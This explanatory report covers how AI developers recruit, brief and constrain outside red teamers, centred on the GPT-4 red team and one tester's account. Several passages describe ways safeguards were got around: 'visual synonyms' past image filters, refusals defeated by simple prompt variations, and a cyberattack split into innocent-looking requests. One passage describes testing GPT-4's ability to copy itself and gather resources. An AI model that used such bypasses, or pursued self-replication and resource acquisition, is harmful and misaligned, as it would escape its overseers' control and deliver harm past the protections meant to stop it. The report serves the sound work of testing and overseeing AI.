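# External red teaming of frontier AI models: how outside testers are chosen, what they are told, and why some are kept uninformed

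## What is external red teaming of a frontier model?

External red teaming is the practice of asking people outside an AI company to attack and probe its models, usually before release, to find out what can go wrong. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) dates the company's use of the practice to early 2022, when it brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, includes this work in its set of case studies, *What is Red Teaming?* (2023).

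A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so which models qualify changes as better ones come out. California Senate Bill 53 (2025) uses a criterion that is easier to check. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on extra data). Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated, a state department has to recommend every year from 2027 whether to change it.

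### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Security professionals then adopted it for people who try to get into a building or computer network the way a real attacker would. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity and its meaning loosened. Much of AI red teaming consists of typing requests to a chatbot and reading its replies, so a red teamer may never hack anything. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models this way, with tasks such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.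 A prompt that gets a model past its restrictions is called a jailbreak.

At its core, red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws, but definitions differ. The Frontier Model Forum includes attacks on a system's data and infrastructure as well as on its outputs. OpenAI describes red teaming as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks "in a structured way", which doesn't require anyone to act as an attacker. Most participants at a December 2024 workshop, described in CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), thought red teaming has to be adversarial, though some practitioners disagree. Nobody clearly separates red teaming from finding out what a model can do.

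Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, as CSET points out, but it can't prove that the model has none. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, the finding is valid however little the tester knew about the model. If the tester finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the tester may have had too little time, the wrong version or no idea where to look. A test that misses a real danger has produced a false negative, and most of the debate about how developers treat outside testers is about this kind of error.

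### Why a developer would want outsiders

Developers have their own red teams. Microsoft had more than 50 of its specialists attack Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4, in weekly rounds. They found new risks even though they already had a list from earlier tests of the underlying model, so it isn't obvious that a company needs outside testers.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four goals for inviting outside testers. One is to discover new risks, especially when a model can do something its predecessors couldn't. When outsiders tested GPT-4o's speech feature, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their recordings to build a check that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

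Another goal is to stress-test safeguards, which are the trained refusals, input and output filters, and usage monitoring meant to stop a model from producing harmful content or taking harmful actions. Red teamers working on DALL-E got around the ban on sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the banned content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system.

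Outsiders also bring expertise that a software company lacks, such as knowledge of law, medicine or the politics of a particular region. For example, scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Judging those protocols requires experience running such experiments.

The last goal is independence. When only the company selling a model vouches for it, there is a conflict of interest, which outside testers are supposed to reduce. Ahmad and colleagues, who write about their own employer's practice, cite something outsiders did or found for each of the other three goals, but for this one they offer only the general claim that independent experts strengthen trust. How far that holds surely depends on the terms testers work under. A tester whom the developer picks and briefs, and whose publications it has to approve, has rather limited independence.

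The instructions testers receive also depend on the goal. Ahmad and colleagues report that for exploratory work, OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions and lets people test as they choose. More structured tests have set subjects and a threat model, which is a detailed account of who might use the system to cause harm and what harm they might do.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

An "external tester" is any person or organisation outside the developer who tests its model at its invitation or with its permission. Not all external testers do red teaming. The distinctions between kinds of testing are useful, but the names for them are used inconsistently. In 2024 OpenAI counted the scientists who tested its o1 model as red teamers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserved the term for detailed stress tests of safeguards and gave other kinds of outside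 testing their own names.

In open-ended red teaming, testers get a model and a broad brief, and report the failures they find. With DALL-E 3, they found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images and pictures of self-harm, as well as jailbreaks that led to sexual content. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like some of the testers' own, and used them to build an automatic test that it could rerun on later versions.

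In expert probing, specialists judge what a model is able to do. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology experts to try their own scenarios from beginning to end on a version of the model built not to refuse. The experts scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. Because this version would answer everything, the exercise did not test safeguards. OpenAI wanted to know how close the model could bring a motivated beginner to competence.

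In an independent evaluation an outside organisation applies its own methods and comes to its own conclusion. Such an organisation is a third-party assessor. For GPT-5 the outside evaluations included one by METR, a research group that estimates how long a task a model can complete by itself, and a virology test developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. (In its later report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work "open-ended assessment", by which it means that the assessor chooses the method. It's easy to confuse with open-ended red teaming.)

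Sometimes outsiders review the developer's methods instead of testing the model. Anybody can download and retrain OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, so the company retrained it for harmful purposes itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to do this, so it made little sense for outsiders to repeat the exercise. Instead, assessors spent several weeks reading the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published which changes it adopted and why it rejected the rest. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, a review like this can't catch errors that only show up when somebody runs the tests.

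Embedded assessment brings outside assessors furthest into the developer's organization. The assessor's staff work within the developer and have access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI did not include embedded assessment when it listed the forms of its third-party assessments in 2025.

### What a tester can see

The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. The paper compares this to judging software without being able to read or change its source code. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word it might have produced. White-box access is full access, which lets the tester inspect the weights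 (the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour), see the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer, and retrain it.

The line between grey-box and white-box access is not quite settled. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond black-box access. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that developers often still gave testers only black-box access, though some now also showed them the model's written-out reasoning.

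A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It lets a tester distinguish a model that can't explain how to culture a pathogen from one that can but refuses. The version a tester receives is separate from the depth of access, so it is ordinary for a tester to have black-box access to a helpful-only model, seeing only its outputs.

Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built the system and plans to use it, such as documentation, training data, and the results of internal tests. A tester could in principle have the model's weights without this information, or the information without the weights.

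A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids testers to reveal what they learn, except where the contract allows it. OpenAI says it has assessors sign one so that it can share confidential information with them. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks, and it's often the only place the public learns that outsiders took part. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to disclose, by the day they release a new frontier model, how far they involved third-party evaluators. They can do this in a system card, and the law sets no minimum for what those evaluators get to see.

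### Five decisions

That leaves the developer to decide most of the terms, including who tests, which version of the model to give them, for how long, what to tell them, and what to let them say afterwards.

A company chooses testers based partly on its guess about where the risks are. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and with bias in images. If nobody at the company has thought of a risk, the testers may not include an expert on it.

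The version tested matters because developers keep changing a model until release and afterward. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the worst the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing the finished product shows what users will encounter but leaves little time to change anything.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension of access, alongside the model and information about it. Developers have given outside testers from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Testers who get a few weeks or less mostly use tools they already have, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

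The briefing is what the developer tells testers. It can cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, the company's own test results and its release plans, or hardly any of this. Decisions about briefing, time and access affect one another. A tester with three days can't make much use of a long briefing, and one who doesn't know which safeguards were switched on will have trouble interpreting a refusal.

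The last decision is what assessors may publish, which determines what the public learns about the results of the other four. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors need the company's written approval before they publish, and anything they produced with an unreleased model counts as its confidential information.

Developers have real reasons to withhold information from testers. A leaked jailbreak helps criminals and embarrasses the company, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", partly to protect trade secrets. Withholding information may also improve the test, since real attackers aren't briefed and a tester who starts from the developer's list of worries may never look beyond it. But Casper and colleagues argue that background information makes it easier to design useful tests, and even the Forum suggests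 telling adversarial testers about known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort rediscovering them. In practice, Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts how to jailbreak the model before they began, whereas OpenAI told the GPT-4 red team of 2022 very little. When does withholding information improve the test rather than only benefit the developer?

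## What happened in the first GPT-4 red team, and what changed afterwards?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it the same month. Hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later with a weaker model, then released GPT-4 in March 2023.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, cites more than 50 outside experts and thanks 41 testers by name. OpenAI's case study for the Frontier Model Forum also gives a figure of 41. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include people who advised on a particular risk without joining the red team.

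The testers' fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and law. OpenAI chose people for their earlier work on risks it already had in mind, and it admits that this skewed the group. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thinks its method probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. In *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* report, Murgia (2023) found only one African tester, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo. The testers she interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of them about $100 an hour.

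The red teamers tested a series of versions of GPT-4. The first, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and it would list ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar. Later versions had safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to make the compound. According to Murgia, OpenAI used findings like this one to retrain the model before release.

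One participant, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help. The versions ARC tested were bad at this, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have the version OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI lists both improvements as relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. It concedes that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final model.

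In its account of the red team, OpenAI was fairly open about who took part, which versions they used and where the results were weak, but it left out the briefing. The main source on the briefing is one tester.

### Nathan Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. He told his story in November 2023, about a year after the events, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. There are two versions of it: an essay by Nathan Labenz, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and a longer spoken account, most of which the podcast of 80,000 Hours rebroadcast. (His own answer to the question in the title is that he doesn't think so.)

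His participation is undisputed, since OpenAI thanks him by name in the system card. He also quotes a few of the company's messages. But his account of the conversations with staff, the meeting with a board member and how he was removed relies on his memory, and it is hard to check because he doesn't name anyone else involved.

Labenz first got access as a customer, when OpenAI gave Waymark a preview of the unnamed model in August 2022 because the company had a record of useful feedback. An email encouraged recipients to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". By Labenz's account, this email came with the customer preview, before he had joined the red team, though Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* (2024) later quoted the line as though it were the red team's instructions. In a follow-up interview, OpenAI's staff asked him whether the model might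 be useful for office work. Labenz, who already preferred it to seeing a doctor, thought they had badly underestimated it. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and they invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

Labenz then dropped his other work and tested the model for two months without pay, by his own estimate for 80 hours a week. He remembers only about 30 participants, half of them active. Most knew little about prompting a language model, which took some skill in 2022 because a badly worded request could make a strong model look weak. Labenz writes that OpenAI gave "little direction, encouragement, coaching, best practices, or feedback". He recalls one tester reporting no improvement over GPT-3, the model's much weaker predecessor. Labenz was sure the prompt was at fault and replied with wordings that got far better results.

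If he was right, that report was a false negative that OpenAI could have prevented with an hour of training. It's also the clearest example in his account of a thin briefing damaging the findings.

OpenAI also told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Labenz found the rule odd and partly got around it by typing in benchmark questions one at a time, which gave him a rough idea of how GPT-4 compared with published results. He doesn't report a reason for the rule.

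Labenz was more bothered by how little staff would tell him about what came next. They said that this wasn't the final version and that a release was some way off. But when he asked whether the company had set conditions for how well it had to control the model before launch, they couldn't share any details. They told him there was a plan for controlling later, more powerful models, but that they couldn't describe it. In the account that 80,000 Hours carried, he stresses that he wasn't asking about training techniques or the model's size. Protecting trade secrets therefore doesn't explain the refusal well, unless the release plans were themselves trade secrets.

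Over the two months, Labenz saw three or four versions of the model. One of the later ones, labelled "Safety", came with a sentence of guidance: testers should expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. Labenz found that he could get around its refusals within minutes using very elementary prompting. When he reported this, staff couldn't reproduce the problem and asked whether he was using the new version, so he sent them screenshots. His two accounts differ slightly. In the essay, the model fails to refuse a blunt question about killing people, while in the spoken account it refuses the blunt question but not a small variation. In both accounts the refusals were easy to get around, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on the details.

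### How he left the programme

By this time Labenz thought the model's abilities were growing much faster than OpenAI's means of controlling them. He considered GPT-4 itself safe enough to release and told the company he supported the launch, but he worried about its successors. He warned the red team's organisers that if they couldn't tell him more, he would feel obliged to take his concerns to someone above them. As he remembers it, they neither approved of this nor told him not to do it.

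Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to stay within the chain of command and speak to a board member of the non-profit that governed OpenAI. The board member he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, which astonished him. Labenz says he remembers the meeting vividly, but has recalled it so often that the memory may be somewhat corrupted.

Soon afterwards the organisers called Labenz. They had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, told him this wasn't appropriate and removed him from the programme. A fellow red teamer he had consulted had informed them. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race between AI companies. The board member then wrote that she had learned of Labenz's "indiscretions" and would pursue the matter internally.

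OpenAI's side is easy to understand, because Labenz had described an unreleased product to outsiders, and few companies would keep a tester who did that. The worry about a race also had some basis. According to the system card, expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that quieter publicity and a further six months' delay to the launch would both reduce the pressure to race. Still, Labenz had warned the organisers first. He then went to his friends, partly to find out whether they knew of any plans that would reassure him, and they didn't. He might have kept the secret if OpenAI had told him a little about those plans.

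### His second thoughts

Labenz changed his mind about OpenAI fairly soon. When ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, he ran his saved red-team prompts on it the first day. Users were already finding jailbreaks, but the safeguards were far stronger than those of the "Safety" version. He also thought it was a good sign that OpenAI was trying out the safeguards on a weaker model before releasing GPT-4, and he wrote to the red team's organisers to say so.

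In a later email he advised OpenAI to reconsider keeping red teamers "so in the dark". He argued that showing people alarming abilities and telling them nothing harms their mental health and may radicalise some of them. A tester in that state might do something much worse than consult a few expert friends. By his account, OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently in future, but he doesn't say which.

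By late 2023, Labenz thought he had seen an early part of a larger effort. Staff had told him so at the time, but he couldn't tell how true it was. OpenAI's partner Microsoft, for example, had also been studying GPT-4. According to its case study for the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists probed the raw model after the company learned of it in October 2022, and they also let a small group of national security experts try it. Labenz singles out Microsoft's published research on GPT-4's abilities, and writes that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard if he had known about that work.

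Labenz's findings about the early model were sound as far as anyone can tell. But OpenAI's secrecy kept him, its most diligent tester, from seeing what else the company was doing, so he judged it more careless than it was, which is a different problem from missing a danger. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation "was always better than it appeared to me" during the red team.

He didn't retract everything he had said. One of his original test prompts cast the model as a criminal tricking someone into revealing personal information. He had submitted it in the format OpenAI asked for, and he retried it on each new version of GPT-4. It worked every time until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, which refused the original but still complied with a subtler wording. OpenAI thanked him for each report, but he never learned what had become of the finding.

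### Did other testers share the complaint?

No other member who spoke publicly by name seems to have complained about being uninformed. Many of the people Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI's safety assessment was rigorous. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised by how detailed GPT-4's help with a cyberattack was at first, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over time. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, was less satisfied. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups even in the later versions, and more invented facts in Farsi than in English.

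Paul Röttger tested the model for hateful and violent content, and his experience with feedback was almost the opposite of Labenz's. He told Smith (2023), in *The risk surface is massive*, that he reported harmful answers, tried the same prompts later and got refusals. He was concerned that private companies decide where to draw the line on "awful but lawful" content, with little oversight from auditors or governments.

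Aviv Ovadya, then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was the most openly critical of the others. Vice quotes his worry that red teaming is "far from sufficient". He explained in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) that red teaming finds flaws so that a company can repair its own system, but a model like GPT-4 can damage things outside that system, such as public trust. He wanted developers to give early access to people who defend the affected institutions, an approach he calls "violet teaming". In an essay that Futurism's *How About a Break?* cites, he also complained that companies have little incentive to slow their releases enough to leave time for red teaming.

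Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, wanted testing to continue after release because systems behave differently once people are using them. According to CSET, her employer, she also called for a public ledger of incidents like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud.

This counts only a little against Labenz. The interviews date from the weeks around GPT-4's launch, when journalists mostly wanted to know how dangerous it was. Murgia lists Labenz among her interviewees, and his complaint doesn't appear in her article either. He didn't make it public until November, partly because he feared harming Waymark's relationship with OpenAI. Another tester could also have given interviews that spring without a similar complaint coming out.

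The testers also had quite different jobs. Labenz put in more than 600 hours, working 80 hours a week for two months, while Murgia's interviewees each put in 40 hours at most. A specialist who spends a few evenings testing a model for hate speech may never need to know the release plan. The exercise lasted about six months, so testers who stayed saw the safeguards improve, but Labenz had left by around the end of October.

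Reporting by Sherwood News in 2024 gives some support to Labenz's picture of a distracted team. The publication spoke to four people who had red-teamed OpenAI's models, including Labenz. Most found the process robust and thought that the company had acted on their feedback, but one GPT-4 tester described the organisers as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". Some of what Labenz experienced as secrecy may have been overwork. The organisers refused to discuss release conditions as a matter of policy, but they could have failed to coach testers simply because they lacked time.

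### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a standing pool of outside testers on 19 September 2023 (date from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). Until then it had assembled a new group before each major release. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023) invited anyone with relevant expertise to apply by 1 December and listed 26 fields of interest, from steganography (hiding messages inside other content) to child safety.

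Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but they didn't need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people from varied backgrounds and regions who spoke more than one language. It would pick members for each project as it saw fit and pay them for their time, which could be as little as five hours a year. It might call on them at various stages of a model's development, or to test a model already public. Members would work under an NDA, and some projects might stay confidential indefinitely. Between projects, members could discuss red teaming practices and findings with one another.

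OpenAI was giving testers more structure by the time it tested GPT-4o in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* says that testers got access in phases, with 65 people testing the final model candidates in the last phase. Testers were asked to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and stress-test safeguards as the company developed them. One of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News remembered testing five or six versions over three months, with specific functions to test in each. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues published a description of the company's approach, including what its instructions to testers might contain.

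The evidence doesn't show that Labenz brought about any of these changes, and he doesn't claim that he did. OpenAI describes the network as building on its work with outside experts on DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, and doesn't mention him or any complaint. The reply he remembers suggests that the company saw room for improvement, but it could have learned that from 40 other testers or from its own staff.

### Which complaints did the changes answer?

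The simplest change was in pay. Labenz later heard that others were earning $100 an hour. Nobody had mentioned this to him, and he had never asked. Under the network's terms, everyone who works on a project gets paid.

OpenAI also did much to address the complaint about direction. It gave GPT-4o testers stated tasks, and its written guidance from 2024 includes telling testers about a model's known abilities, its safeguards and the priorities for testing. However, Ahmad and colleagues describe only what instructions "might" contain, so a particular tester isn't guaranteed any of this information.

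The network did less about testers who couldn't prompt well. Its criteria put knowledge of a field first, and a member who gives five hours a year won't learn much about drawing out a model's abilities. Those criteria were better suited to fixing the weakness OpenAI had admitted, a red team drawn largely from the English-speaking West, than the poor prompting Labenz saw. Hiring companies that specialize in attacking models, such as Haize Labs, helps more, and OpenAI was also doing that by 2024. But testers who know both biology and prompting are still rare, and training the biologists to prompt, as Anthropic did in 2023, would have dealt with the problem directly.

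It is unclear whether testers may now run benchmarks. Neither the network's announcement nor the 2024 paper mentions a ban on them. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI has given some testers API access, which lets them test by script, the usual way to run benchmarks. A general ban would therefore be a little strange, but it is still possible.

By 2024 OpenAI had partly answered Labenz's question about release conditions, but publicly rather than in the briefing. Its "Preparedness Framework" rates models on four kinds of catastrophic risk, and Sherwood News reports that OpenAI promised not to release a model that scores "high" or "critical" on any of them. In their 2024 paper, Ahmad and colleagues still don't list release plans or plans for controlling future models among the things instructions may cover, and they conclude that red teaming needs to be combined with thresholds that somebody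 outside the company sets.

OpenAI built automatic tests from testers' prompts for DALL-E 3, and the same paper gives a similar example for GPT-4. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, and the company built further evaluations of this ability. Labenz thought his scam prompt should have become this kind of test. The paper shows that OpenAI had a method for turning findings into tests, but it doesn't commit the company to telling testers which findings it used or why it didn't use others.

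Critics who wanted outside oversight got a little of it. In July 2023 OpenAI and other developers made a joint commitment on testing. Labenz, who had argued for independent audits in his red-team report, welcomed it as a promise to allow them. OpenAI describes it more modestly, as a commitment to invest further in red teaming and advance research on it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology access to models before release, which comes closer to the oversight Röttger had found lacking. Leonard Tang, the head of Haize Labs, doubted that the agency had specified clearly enough what to test for. The network partly addressed Frase's concerns by allowing for testing after release, but it did not provide a public record of incidents.

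The later changes did least to address the complaint that ended Labenz's participation. Neither the network's announcement nor the 2024 paper offers testers anyone else to tell, such as a board member or an outside body, if they think the organisers are ignoring a serious danger. Contact between members doesn't solve this, since the first red team already had a shared Slack channel, and a fellow tester reported Labenz. If a member of the new network had done what Labenz did, OpenAI could have removed that person too, this time citing a standard NDA.

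## How do developers choose outside testers?

OpenAI admitted that it had skewed the GPT-4 red team towards risks it already had in mind. This is hard to avoid, because developers usually list the harms they fear and then look for people who know about them.

### From a list of harms to a team

Making the list is called threat modelling, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a structured way of identifying, analysing and ranking a system's possible risks. Staff can draw on early test results that show where the new model may be stronger, problems that earlier products caused, and how they expect people to use the system.

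The staff then divide the list into test areas and give each area some starting questions, which ideally cover what the harm is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. For cybersecurity, they ask what attackers and defenders could do with the model, and whether it makes their work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. For bias, one question is whether the model treats people differently by race or religion when used for hiring or credit decisions. Questions this specific make it fairly clear whom to recruit.

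Some areas may not need human testers. If researchers already trust a benchmark for an area, the developer can run that instead, so human testers are most useful where automatic tests are weak or don't exist yet.

Testing priorities differ between products, so OpenAI recruited very different testers for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. Its priorities for GPT-4 included the model's ability to act on its own and seek power, which is barely a concern with an image generator. Ahmad and colleagues say the ideal team may also vary in age, gender, education, location and language.

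Employees usually draw up the first list, since they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. Outsiders can add to it once they start testing, but by then the company has chosen most of its outside testers.

Even within a well-chosen area, the results can depend a lot on which experts the company asks. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0.

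Another problem is that experts in a field often can't prompt well, as Nathan Labenz complained about the GPT-4 red team. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, addressed this by pairing each of five biologists with a specialist in language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts on plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The plant experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from those teams, and the best of the microbiologists' teams beat one of the plant experts' teams on every measure.

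The exercise was designed to test whether the model can stand in for scarce experts, and it included only five teams. Still, it suggests that a developer who can't find a biologist with prompting skills can get much of the benefit by pairing a biologist with a skilled prompter. Specialists remain useful for judging the answers. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

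### The ways in

Once a developer knows what expertise it wants, it can recruit testers in several ways, some of which give it more control than others over who takes part.

| Route | Who qualifies | Who does the vetting | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | People who know a field on the developer's list | The developer | About $100 an hour for most GPT-4 testers |
| Specialist firms | Companies skilled at attacking AI systems | The developer, before signing a contract | A fee, which developers rarely publish |
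| Non-profit evaluators | Organisations with their own tests for a particular danger | The developer | OpenAI offers money or free use of its models; some decline |
| Academic groups | Researchers who study how models fail or what new ones can do | The developer | The same offer from OpenAI, if they work as assessors |
| Government institutes | Staff hired by the state | The state vets staff; the developer grants access | The state pays its staff |
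| Biological bounties | People experienced in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | The developer, by invitation or application | $25,000 for the first full success in OpenAI's 2025 bounty for ChatGPT Agent |
| Open competitions | Anyone who accepts the rules | Usually nobody | Prizes, such as a $500,000 fund for OpenAI's 2025 contest on gpt-oss |

Developers hire specialist firms mostly for their persistence and skill at attacking models. Anthropic hired two to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated.

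Bounties pay testers for results instead of time. OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT Agent sought a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers. A winning entry could also be used to get dangerous help from a commercial product, so OpenAI vetted applicants and made them sign an NDA.

The contest on gpt-oss could be open to everyone because anybody could already download the model. Competitions can also help test models that the contestants never see. The security company Gray Swan runs a public arena where people compete to break AI systems, and it uses their techniques to train an automated attacker. According to Anthropic's card, this attacker got useful information out of Fable 5.1 on only two of 200 risky questions.

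Anthropic also recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms to do adversarial testing. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gives no pay rates.

### Who gets named

OpenAI thanked its GPT-4 testers by name. Anthropic's card names the contracted firms but describes its chemical and biological experts only by field. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, though a good one could be that people known to have planned catastrophes with an unrestricted model might attract unwelcome attention. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether those experts have conflicts of interest.

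Other developers also differ in how much they disclose about their outside testers. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside assessors. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists the fields its red teamers came from, such as cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning, but doesn't name any of them. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government review models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

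### Can a company pick its own examiners?

A company that picks its own testers may end up with the ones it finds easy to work with, even if it acts honestly. OpenAI answers that it never makes payment depend on the results, that outside organisations use their own methods, and that several have published their own reports. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all done so.

These rules address the crudest conflict of interest, paying for a favourable verdict, but not the evaluator's interest in winning the next contract. An evaluator of unreleased models needs access to them, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that make them, even if nobody threatens it.

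The developer also often decides whether a reported break counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had done only what its policy allows. In one, the model had found and patched a security hole. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model.

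Anthropic's reading is plausible, and it published enough detail for others to disagree with it. But a sensible criminal would also split up the task and use a second model. An examiner with authority to decide the result might have counted those four sessions against the safeguards.

### What testers gain from early access

Testers also have their own interests. Labenz first saw GPT-4 because his company was an OpenAI customer, and he could have planned products around it months before his competitors knew it existed. A security firm can sell its experience of attacking an unreleased model, and an academic gets a head start on a paper.

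OpenAI's standard contract terms let assessors use their work for research and teaching, with the company's approval, but not commercially. These terms can stop a firm from selling a report, but the firm's staff still keep the knowledge they gained. OpenAI also asked applicants to its Red Teaming Network to have no conflicts of interest.

A ban on everyone with a commercial interest would be too restrictive, because it would exclude most of the companies that are good at breaking models. It seems better to publish testers' interests next to their findings, as medical journals do for authors, though this only works if the developer names the testers.

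### Harms that the chosen experts don't see

The first GPT-4 red team had few members from outside the English-speaking West, and one of its testers, Roya Pakzad, found more invented facts in Farsi than in English. Automated tests may now make up for this by covering more languages than a small team could. For instance, Anthropic tests harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

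This helps only up to a point, because the list doesn't include Farsi or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa. More importantly, a question about election fraud translated into Hindi tests whether the model refuses in Hindi, but someone has to know which rumours would start a riot in a particular Indian state before they can write a test about them. For its longer test conversations, Anthropic has its own policy experts specify who the simulated user is and what they want, so any gaps in the experts' knowledge carry over into the tests.

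### The Sora protest

In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. Their open letter said OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They weren't against using AI in art, but they felt they were really there to make the product look friendly to artists. According to the letter, hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback for free, a few would have their films screened after a competition, and OpenAI had to approve any work before the artists shared it.

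OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after about three hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool.

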